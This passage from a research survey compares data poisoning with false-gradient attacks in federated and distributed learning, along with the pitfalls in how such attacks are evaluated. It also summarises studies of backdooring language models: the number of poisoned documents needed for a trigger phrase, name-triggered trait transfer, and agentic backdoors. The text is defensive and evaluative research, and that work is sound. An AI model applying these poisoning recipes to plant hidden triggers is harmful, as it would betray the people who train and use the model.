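For the trimmed mean, a multiple of 3 standard deviations can be much too small. The server discards the 10 largest and 10 smallest values in each coordinate, but the experiments include up to 45 malicious workers. With 45, at least 35 of their values remain and shift the result by about 1.5 standard deviations. If they sent values 30 standard deviations away, the shift would be about 13 standard deviations. At these higher rates of malicious workers, label flipping approached the harm of a moderate gradient attack, but the same workers could have done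 much more harm.

A fairer test would give both attackers the same workers and the same batches. The gradient attacker would replace the workers' messages, choosing its multiple to do the most damage, and the label flipper could relabel as much of the workers' data as it liked.

### When the plain average is the better defence

If flipped labels can get past a median, the learner should sometimes use a plain average instead of a stronger robust aggregator, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They proved that the average has the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor, when workers hold sufficiently different data and the attacker can only change labels.

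This made-up example with five gradients shows how the ranking can reverse. Four workers are honest, and their gradients average 2 in every row.

| Honest gradients | Fifth message | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | −2, from flipped labels | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | −2, from flipped labels | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | −1,000, a false gradient | 200.4 | 2 |

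When the honest workers agree, the median removes the attack completely. When one honest worker has unusual data, the median also excludes that worker's gradient, which does more harm than the attack. The average includes every honest gradient and is safe as long as the attacker can't send a very large message. It fails in the last row because the attacker can send one there.

Peng and colleagues make this precise with two numbers. $\xi$ is the greatest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the average of the honest workers' gradients, and $A$ is the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that average. A poisoned worker follows the protocol, but any number of its labels may have been changed. If a share $\delta$ of the workers are poisoned, averaging everyone's gradients gives a result at most $\delta A$ from the honest average, because each poisoned gradient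 is at most $A$ away.

The limit is different for a robust aggregator, whose output lies within $\kappa\xi$ of the honest average, where $\kappa$ depends on the aggregator and the share $\delta$ of poisoned workers. No aggregator can achieve a $\kappa$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, which exceeds 1 once $\delta$ exceeds a third, and none can guarantee any $\kappa$ if half the workers are poisoned.

Training measures its error here by the squared length of the honest loss's gradient, averaged over the run. Besides terms that vanish as training continues, a lasting error remains, of order

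$$\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \kappa^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust aggregator}.$$

The proofs give both terms the same constant. For $\delta$ up to a third, the mean therefore has the smaller bound, even against an ideal robust aggregator, whenever

$$A < \frac{\xi}{1-2\delta}.$$

With one poisoned worker in ten, $A$ has to be less than $1.25\,\xi$.

These theorems assume a smooth loss, not necessarily convex, with a lower limit, bounded random variation within each worker's data, and workers who send running averages of their gradients. The result for the mean also requires $A$ to be finite, and the restriction to labels matters here. For softmax regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that relabelling cannot raise $A$ above a limit set by the inputs. If each honest worker also holds one class that no other honest worker has, $\xi$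 is of the same order as this limit.

Two quantities of "the same order" can still differ by a large constant factor. With ten classes and nine honest workers, the inequalities from Peng and colleagues allow $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$, well above the threshold of 1.25. The evidence that $A$ and $\xi$ are close comes from their experiments, in which they measured both during training.

The table below compares the guarantees when $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order. FABA repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average, and centred clipping limits how far each message can pull the result from a reference point. The last two columns give the bounds for particular values of $\delta$ without constants, so they indicate how quickly each bound grows rather than the error to expect.

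| Aggregator | Order of the lasting error | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.020\,\xi^2$ | $9\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | $0.1\,\xi^2$ | $0.3\,\xi^2$ |
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.01\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |

Since upper bounds alone can't settle which method is better, Peng and colleagues add a lower bound. Any method that treats workers alike, without knowing who is poisoned, has a worst-case error of at least

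$$\tfrac18\,\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2).$$

The argument again uses two situations that look identical to the server but have different correct answers. When $A$ is at most of order $\xi$, the mean matches this limit up to a constant. Other aggregation rules can't improve on its worst case by more than that constant, though one may still do better on a particular dataset.

### What the experiments show about the reversal

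Peng and colleagues used ten workers, one of them poisoned, and divided the data evenly at random, with moderate differences between workers, or with one class per worker. They trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With one class per worker, the mean was the most accurate aggregator for all three models. When the data were evenly split, the robust aggregators did not have this disadvantage, and the mean was clearly the worst for softmax regression.

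The poisoned worker either replaced each digit $y$ with $9-y$ throughout training, or gave each example the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. These attacks differ in timing, because the first is one-shot and the second is recomputed, and also in which wrong labels they use. Either difference could explain a gap between them, so the comparison does not provide the missing test of timing.

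A more detailed set of runs varied how much the workers' data differed and how strong the one-shot attack was. The parameter $\beta$ controls how the classes are spread over the workers, and smaller values give workers more distinct data. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look poisoned. The table gives some of the two-layer network's accuracies on MNIST, in percent.

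| $\beta$ | Labels flipped by the poisoned worker | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
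| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, the robust aggregators were less accurate than the plain mean even with every label correct, and the trimmed mean was 14.5 points behind. Flipping all the poisoned worker's labels lowered the plain mean's accuracy by 9.5 points, slightly more than it lowered that of any of the other four aggregators. The plain mean was still the most accurate under attack because it had started so far ahead. Calling it "more robust" is accurate if robustness means accuracy under attack, but not if it means losing the least accuracy when an attack begins.

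The reversal also requires very distinct data when the attack is strong. Peng and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$, and the mean was best in 21 of 36 combinations, including all six without flipping. When the poisoned worker flipped every label, the mean was best only at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.1$, LFighter beat it by 11 points.

Test accuracy may also understate how well an aggregator defends the honest workers. When each worker holds one class, the poisoned worker has the only examples of its digit. A server that identified and excluded this worker would not learn to recognise that digit, and would lose about ten points of accuracy. The theorems measure error only on the honest workers' data, so they don't count this loss.

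### Why evenly split data did not protect the median

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also split their data evenly, yet their flips did damage under the median and the trimmed mean. When Peng and colleagues split their data evenly, the robust aggregators mostly stayed close to their accuracy without an attack. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack was stronger, because they chose the most harmful flips and raised the global rate as high as 45%, whereas Peng and colleagues' main experiments poisoned one worker in ten with a simple rule.

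Random variation between batches may be another reason. Workers with identically distributed data still send different gradients if each uses only a few examples, and an aggregator can't tell this variation from a real difference in data. For plain SGD, Peng and colleagues' analysis gives lasting errors of order

$$\kappa^2(\sigma^2+\xi^2)\ \text{ for a robust aggregator}, \qquad \delta^2(\sigma^2+A^2)\ \text{ for the mean},$$

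where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a worker's gradient. Splitting the data evenly brings $\xi$ close to zero but leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. Peng and colleagues' workers sent running averages, which smooth out most of this variation. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used ordinary mini-batch SGD, so their robust aggregators had to cope with all of it.

Write access creates a further difficulty for robust aggregators. Suppose the attacker has access to a share $k$ of the workers and flips a share $b$ of each one's labels, in the same way everywhere. If flipping all of a worker's labels would move its gradient by $D$, flipping a share $b$ moves it by about $bD$, and the plain average moves by

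$$k \cdot bD = \rho D .$$

The effect on the average depends only on the total number of flipped labels, unless wider access also lets the attacker choose more harmful flips. A robust aggregator's guarantee depends on how many workers are poisoned, however few of their labels are flipped. At $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, only 5% of the labels are wrong, but no robust aggregator has a guarantee because half the workers are poisoned.

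The plain average helps only if the learner can be sure that attackers can send nothing but gradients of real inputs with permitted labels, so it is still not a safe default.

### When there is no central server

The same reversal can occur when workers exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network, where it also depends on which workers are connected. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, compare a weighted mean with robust aggregators in this setting. They choose the weights so that each worker has the same total influence over the network in the long run, which means that one poisoned worker in ten has a tenth of the influence wherever it is in the network.

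A worker that uses a robust aggregator has to assess its neighbours' models from the few messages it receives. If ten workers form a ring and one is poisoned, each of the poisoned worker's neighbours combines its own model with one honest model and one poisoned model. The poisoned share is 10% across the network but a third at those two workers, and at a third FABA's guarantee no longer holds. Discarding messages can also cut honest workers off from data that only a distant part of the network holds.

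In a test on MNIST, each of ten workers held images of a single digit, and one worker had flipped labels. The weighted mean performed well on both networks tested. All five robust aggregators did worse than the weighted mean on one of the networks, although the poisoned worker used the same flipping rule on both.

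## Which other differences between papers distort the comparison?

The comparison of label flips with false gradients may have mixed different batch sizes and units of budget. Such differences can remain even when two papers give their attackers the same knowledge, permitted actions and timing. Several groups have measured their effects, and some change an attack's success rate by more than 80 percentage points.

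### The victim's training recipe

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) retested four published attacks that make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. All four alter the pixels of the poisoned images but not their labels. Feature collision changes images until the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the target image. Convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images. The other two, the clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors, cause errors on images that contain a small patch.

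The researchers recreated each attack's original test, then changed parts of it. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes. A dash means the original test already had that feature.

| Test conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original test | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
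| Normalised and augmented data, SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Pixels may change by at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network first trained on a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |

With data augmentation, the learner randomly crops and mirrors each image before computing its gradient, so the network rarely sees the exact pixels the attacker designed. Feature collision and convex polytope also depend on the exact target photograph. Mirroring that photograph cut their success to 7% and 40%, respectively.

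For these two attacks, the second row changes both the data processing and the optimizer, because their original tests used Adam. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept Adam and changed only the data processing, feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials and convex polytope in 37%. Switching to SGD then lowered convex polytope's rate by another 25 points (the paper's main text puts the drop at 18) but raised feature collision's by 9, which may be due to chance. Their general claim that SGD makes models much harder to poison therefore clearly holds for only one of the two attacks. Bouaziz and colleagues found, by contrast, that availability attacks did less damage to their convolutional network when it was trained with Adam than with SGD.

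Training from scratch made the largest difference. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, the attacker could slightly alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the learner started from random weights. Five of the six attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials. The sixth, the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, succeeded in 26%. Its success rate was 45% when the learner used the architecture the attacker had prepared for, and 8% on the least favourable architecture. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack, succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew a fixed, already trained part of the network, but in only 2.3% when the learner trained from scratch.

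Data augmentation can also bias a comparison between poisoned data and false gradients. The learner crops and mirrors a poisoned image before computing a gradient from it, but a Byzantine worker's message arrives after that step. Augmentation can therefore weaken the poisoner without affecting the gradient attacker. To control for this, experimenters should test both attacks on a learner with an ordinary training recipe and let the poisoner optimise its images over many random crops.

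### Tests that flatter a defence or an attack

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 defences for federated learning and identified six common weaknesses in how researchers had tested them. Under different conditions, they then reran three defences: the trimmed mean; FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates differ from a prediction based on their past behaviour; and FedRecover, which uses stored updates to repair a model after an attack. A fifth of the clients were malicious and sent false updates, unless the table gives another figure.

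| Weakness | How common | What the new tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset is too easy | About 30% used only MNIST | An attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| All clients hold similar data | About 50% | When clients' data became more varied, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59%; without an attack it fell only from 88% to 86% |
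| The training algorithm is slow | About 40% | On MNIST, the attack cost 15 points over 2,000 rounds of the slow algorithm, but 2 points over 50 rounds of federated averaging |
| The system is small | Only 24% tested large networks of devices | With over 300,000 clients, an attack had no effect on a plain average when under 2% were malicious |
| The attack is simple | About 40% | On MNIST with federated averaging, FLDetector caught every malicious client in one test but missed all of them when the attack targeted its prediction rule |
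| Only overall accuracy counts | Only 4% gave results for individual clients | On CIFAR-10 with one dominant class, overall accuracy under attack was 48%, but the average over classes was 27% |

Most of these weaknesses make a defence look stronger than it is. The slow algorithm makes it look weaker, because it gives the attacker 2,000 opportunities instead of 50. A gradient attack over a long run may look more powerful than a poisoning attack over a short one only because it acts more often. Reporting the number of rounds in which the attacker takes part, or comparing the attacks after equal numbers of rounds, would reveal this.

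The result for the large system also depends on the strength of the attack. Training used 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds. If 1% of all clients are malicious, about 39% of rounds will include at least one of them. By the lemma of Blanchard and colleagues, one malicious client can set a plain average to any vector if it can estimate what the others send. The attack probably did no damage because its messages were too small, and the result doesn't show that averaging is safe at this scale.

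The last row shows how the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Under the same attack, overall accuracy was 43% on the ordinary, balanced version of CIFAR-10 and 48% for the model trained on imbalanced data, which suggests that the latter withstood the attack better. But much of its score came from the dominant class, which also made up a large part of the test, and it recognised most other classes poorly.

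Khan and colleagues class label flipping as a simple attack. A defence paper that compares it with a carefully tuned gradient attack is likely to exaggerate the difference between data poisoning and gradient attacks. A fair comparison needs both attacks to be designed for the defence they face.

### Does a percentage measure the attacker's budget?

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Two papers that each poisoned 1% of the data could therefore rank these attacks in opposite orders if their training sets differed in size. Each attack kept its original training setup, so these results don't compare the attacks fairly, but they do show that "1% poisoned" can describe very different tests.

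In language models, the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds per setting.

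The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). One attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number depended on other settings. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number needed for 80% success on the smallest dataset from 20 to 90. Models also needed more poisoned examples when a batch contained many of them.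 The researchers suggest that the model has to take a certain number of consecutive steps on poisoned data, so an attacker who puts all the poison in a few batches would waste some of it. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues call the gibberish attack "denial of service", but the model works normally without the trigger, so in this report's terms it is an integrity attack. Their finding probably doesn't carry over to availability attacks, because whether an attacker can reverse the average gradient depends on their share of the batch, as derived earlier.

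The later paper *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also supports the count as a measure for backdoors. Across 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where neither the count nor the share is enough to predict the result. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A model trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

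Both cases had the same number of poisoned examples, but their share fell from 100% to under 5%. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so extra training steps didn't explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when none or all were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. The following made-up version has two features, the task (writing lists), with value 1 when present, and the trigger (the name), with value 0.5. The model predicts the trait, answering in German, as

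$$w_1\cdot \text{task} + w_2\cdot\text{trigger}.$$

Every poisoned example has both features (the task and the name) and the trait, so $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and regularisation favours the smallest pair, $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. In an ordinary conversation that mentions the name, the prediction is only $0.5\times0.4 = 0.2$. Adding a clean example, which has the task but neither the name nor the trait, forces $w_1$ to 0 and $w_2$ to 2. The prediction from the name alone is then $0.5\times2 = 1$. The clean data strengthen the backdoor because the model can no longer use the task to predict the trait and must rely on the name.

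Trigger strength is also part of the budget, so two attacks that poison the same fraction of the data can have different budgets. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron trained on two overlapping clusters of data, where a fraction $\pi$ of the data is poisoned. The trigger strength needed grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron's internal features stay almost fixed during training, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if the neuron learns new features. Reducing the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100 times stronger in the first case and 10 times stronger in the second.

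Papers on language models also measure the amount of poison differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the poisoning rate by tokens instead of documents, and inserts poisoned text without removing any clean text. An attack that replaces clean documents would also leave less clean data for training. If papers reported the number and length of poisoned documents and the amount of clean data, readers could convert one measure into another.

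### When to measure, and which runs to count

The reported damage can depend on when researchers measure it. Early stopping reduced the harm from poisoned data in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, so a table of final accuracies would have made the same attacks look stronger. For backdoors, researchers sometimes report the peak success rate during training, which favours the attacker because the learner may not stop at that point. Clarke and colleagues normally report the final rate and state where they use the peak instead.

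Language models usually go through several stages of training, and an attack's measured strength can depend on the stage at which it is tested. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the poison's effect after pre-training was roughly the same across model sizes. After instruction fine-tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a different kind of attack became stronger after fine-tuning. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded on 0.2% of prompts after pre-training and on 22.5% after the first stage of fine-tuning.

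That second figure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts triggers the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32},$$

which is already 27.5% when $p$ is 1%. A score of 22.5% is compatible with a success rate per attempt anywhere from 0.8%, if all prompts are equally vulnerable, to 22.5%, if the attack always works on 22.5% of the prompts and never on the rest. The paper also reports the rate for single attempts, which is the figure to compare with other studies.

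Averages over runs can also mislead. Suppose an attack reduces three networks to 10% accuracy and leaves a fourth at 66%. The mean is 24%, although no network had an accuracy near that. Results can vary widely even when training appears to have gone the same way in each run. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, four runs ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Souly and colleagues show the lowest and highest values over their three seeds, which reveals such differences better than a mean does. With only a few runs, a paper can list every result.

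Small numbers of trials make all of these figures uncertain. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original study of the hidden-trigger backdoor used ten trials on CIFAR-10. Five successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the success rate. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used only a few pairs of classes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the feature collision test with its usual pair, frogs and aeroplanes, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 92% for random pairs.

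Leaving out failures also biases the comparison. An attack that works in one run out of five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten runs, so readers learn little from the best run alone. Reported failures also help locate a threshold. Souly and colleagues reported that 100 documents were not enough, so readers know the minimum for their attack is between 100 and 250.

### Adding one capability at a time

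*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses a design that separates many of these differences. It studies how much a model reveals about its training data, using an attacker who has to guess whether the data included one particular example. The learner uses DP-SGD, a version of SGD that limits each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to each update.

This procedure provides a guarantee called differential privacy. Take two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible training outcomes. If training ends in that set with probability $P$ on one dataset and $P'$ on the other, then

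$$P\le e^{\varepsilon}P'+\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is a very small probability. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows more leakage. Theory gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and an attack gives a lower estimate. If the attacker wrongly reports the example as present at a rate FP, and misses it at a rate FN, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FP}}{\text{FN}},$$

and the same holds with FP and FN exchanged. The researchers repeated most attacks 1,000 times and used the upper confidence limits of both error rates, so the estimates are cautious.

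They tested six attackers, each with more power than the one before.

| Attacker | What it can do in addition | Measured $\varepsilon$ | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Query the finished model about an ordinary example | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| Static poison | Design the example before training | Roughly a tenth of the limit | 1 to 10 |
| Intermediate models | See the model throughout training | 0.25 (shopping records) | 2 |
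| Adaptive poison | Design a new example at every step | 0.37 (shopping records) | 2 |
| False gradient | Insert a gradient directly | 0.3 | 1 |
| Malicious dataset | Choose all the other training data too | 3.6 | 4 |

The two results for shopping records are the easiest to compare, since they share a dataset, a privacy limit and access to the model. Measured leakage rose from 0.25 to 0.37 when the attacker recomputed the poison. This comparison is close to the timing control missing from the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, although the goal is different. But the attacker's method also changed. The static attacker inserts one example and later checks the model's loss on it, while the adaptive attacker inserts a series of different examples, each designed to change the loss on another example that it never inserts.

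The false-gradient attacker is also informative because DP-SGD limits the length of every gradient, so the attacker can't benefit from sending a huge vector, which was its main advantage in the earlier mean-estimation example. Its attack leaked more than the adaptive poisoner's, but the two attacks again differed in two ways. The false-gradient attacker could choose a direction that perhaps no example could produce, and it looked for a pattern in the weights instead of measuring the loss.

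The last attacker used a deliberately unrealistic setup. Nasr and colleagues gave the training images the labels that the untrained model already assigned to them and set the learning rate to zero, so that the honest examples interfered as little as possible. The measured leakage came close to the proven limit, so the limit can't be much lower without further assumptions about the attacker. This doesn't show that ordinary training leaks as much.

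Each attacker keeps the powers of the previous one, so how much a power seems to help depends on the order in which the researchers add it. Seeing the intermediate models helped only slightly when the poison was fixed, but the adaptive attacker needs that access to design its next example. Testing every feasible combination of powers would avoid this problem. To compare data with gradients this way, researchers would vary the message, the timing and access to the weights separately, while keeping the learner and the measure of success the same.

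The number of trials also limits how high an estimate such a test can give. Even if the attacker guessed correctly in all 1,000 trials, the estimate could not exceed 5.60. With 100 trials, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 3.3, which is below the 3.6 that the strongest attacker achieved. An experiment that small would have shown a gap between attack and theory caused only by its sample size.

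### What a paper must report

| Item | Details needed to compare the attack with another |
|---|---|
| Goal | Availability or integrity; the exact definition of success; the number of attempts allowed per input |
| Knowledge | Access to weights, architecture, aggregator, honest data and honest gradients |
| Message | Feasible set for data; any limit on the length of gradients |
| Timing | Steps at which the attacker sees the model and acts; number of distinct poisoned examples |
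| Budget | Share of each batch, of the dataset and of the workers; absolute counts; write access; whether poison replaces clean data |
| Learner | Dataset size, architecture, starting weights, optimiser, learning rate, augmentation, length of training, any later clean training |
| Defence | Aggregator and its settings; how data differ between workers; whether the attack targets this defence |
| Result | Accuracy without an attack; best and final values; every run or the full range; number of trials; settings in which the attack failed |

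## Which real systems let an attacker act at every step?

The data poisoner in the CIFAR-10 experiments could read the current weights, contribute a guaranteed share of every batch, and submit new images at every step. None of the deployed systems below gives a data poisoner all three powers. Gradient attackers come closer to this worst case, especially in networks that let strangers help train a model over the internet.

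| System | What the attacker sees during training | What it can send | How often it can act | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning on phones | Current weights, when the server picks one of its phones | Any update, often with a cap on length | Many rounds for a large group, few for one phone | Probably tiny |
| Phones that upload data instead | Nothing | Training data | Once | Probably tiny |
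| Open training networks | Current weights | Any update that passes the checks | Every round for which it is selected | Unknown |
| Web-scale pretraining | Nothing | Web pages or images | Once per collection | Small but cheap |
| Learning from user feedback | Answers from each released version | Prompts and reactions | Once per update, from hours to months apart | Unknown, probably small |

### Phones that train a shared model

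Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that attackers in large federated systems control too few phones to do much harm. They estimate that an attacker could control at most 0.01% of clients to send forged updates, or 0.1% to poison data. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts rather than counts of compromised phones. They also argue from cost. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million in hardware alone at their price of about $25 each. The 25% that many attack papers assume would be 250 million phones, and anyone who controlled that many could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

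They then simulated attacks on a plain average at these rates. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split among 34,000 clients, the paper's introduction reports that accuracy fell by 10 percentage points with forged updates and 2 with poisoned data. The results section reports about 2 and 5, so the paper contradicts itself on which attack did more harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.7 and 1.5 points, but the first figure is hard to interpret because 0.01% of the simulation's 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. With robust aggregators, including simple norm-bounding, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one point.

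The results for the plain average are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The server picked 50 clients per round, so forgers who controlled 0.01% of clients would appear in only two or three of the 500 FEMNIST rounds. When one appeared, it could multiply its update by a factor such as $10^{20}$ and stop the model from learning any further. But the researchers scored each run by the highest accuracy it reached, so the small losses in accuracy may mostly reflect how far training had got before the first attack.

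Real systems can pick far more clients. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) describes live training on English-language keyboards with 6,500 phones per round and about 3,000 rounds. If 0.01% of phones were compromised, the chance that a round included at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{6500}\approx 48\%.$$

An attacker with that many phones would see the current model and send a new message in about every second round, which is close to the worst-case assumption about timing. Without limits on the updates, the attacker would ruin a plain average almost at once. The live system, however, capped the length of every update to protect privacy. By the inequality derived earlier, one forged update among 6,500 can reverse the average only if the honest mean is shorter than about 1/6,500 of that cap. This protection fails if an attacker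 can bypass the cap, which might be possible where phones apply it to their own updates.

A single phone could act much less often. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's older system let each phone contribute only once in a set period, for example 144 hours. According to *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024), a timer on the phone enforced the limit, so an attacker who had broken into the phone might have been able to bypass it.

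Google has since changed the design. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, which now trains models for Gboard, each phone uploads encrypted training data once, and secure hardware on the server side then runs the whole training process. Phones no longer send gradients or receive intermediate models. Google made the change for privacy and efficiency, but it also means that an attacker who controls a phone can only poison the data once, before training starts, as long as the secure hardware works as intended. The effect is similar to that of the zero-knowledge proofs that Boudou and colleagues proposed, since all of the attacker's gradients now come from data chosen in advance.

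Federated learning among banks or hospitals has at most about a hundred participants, and all of them take part in every round. One dishonest participant would therefore see every version of the model and send at least 1% of the updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a dishonest participant unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They tested only poisoned data from the institutions' own users, which had no effect even when the server used a plain average of the updates.

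### Random participation and mixed data

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also argue that published attacks assume too much. Despite its title, the study is a simulation, in which the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round and 1% to 10% of clients are malicious. Those shares are still 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

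Chen and colleagues compared backdoor attacks under ideal conditions and under harder ones, where clients held different mixes of data, had unequal computing power and sometimes lost their connection. Under ideal conditions, several attacks worked almost every time on many datasets. Under the harder conditions, their success depended heavily on the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did much worse. On a set of shopping records, one attack had a high success rate at only one contamination level, where the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, so a developer would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

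The harder conditions changed the data, devices and connections all at once, so the results don't show which change weakened the attacks. The results also cover only backdoors. The researchers' software includes attacks on overall accuracy, but the paper leaves those results out, so it doesn't test Shejwalkar and colleagues' main conclusion.

Chen and colleagues calculate the chance that the server picks a client in five given rounds in a row, to show how rarely an attacker gets to act. With a tenth of the clients picked each time, it is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. That is correct for one client, but attackers can cooperate. If 10 of the 100 clients work together, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and in all five rounds with a probability of about 13%. Random selection does more to limit the attackers' share of the clients in a round. To be 99% sure of holding at least four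 of the ten places, they would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients.

A survey of 14 federated-learning platforms found that only three offered robust aggregators such as Krum, so many developers may be relying on attackers being rare.

### Networks that anyone can join

The low percentages for phones depend on how hard phones are to break into. An attacker doesn't need to break in when a project invites strangers to contribute. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports training a language model with 1.2 billion parameters this way, using a blockchain to coordinate and reward participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) extends the approach to 72 billion parameters. Each participant trains a copy of the model on assigned data and returns a "pseudo-gradient", the total change in the weights from local training. An attacker who joins can respond to the current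 weights in every round they are selected for, much like the gradient attackers in research papers.

The network has defences that a plain average lacks. A program called a validator checks that participants are in sync with the shared model and tests whether some of their submissions reduce the loss on a small sample of data. It ranks participants over time and selects each round's contributors. The system also normalises every pseudo-gradient, so an attacker can't dominate the average by sending a very large one. An update that visibly damages the model should score badly, but a backdoor would be harder to catch because it can leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

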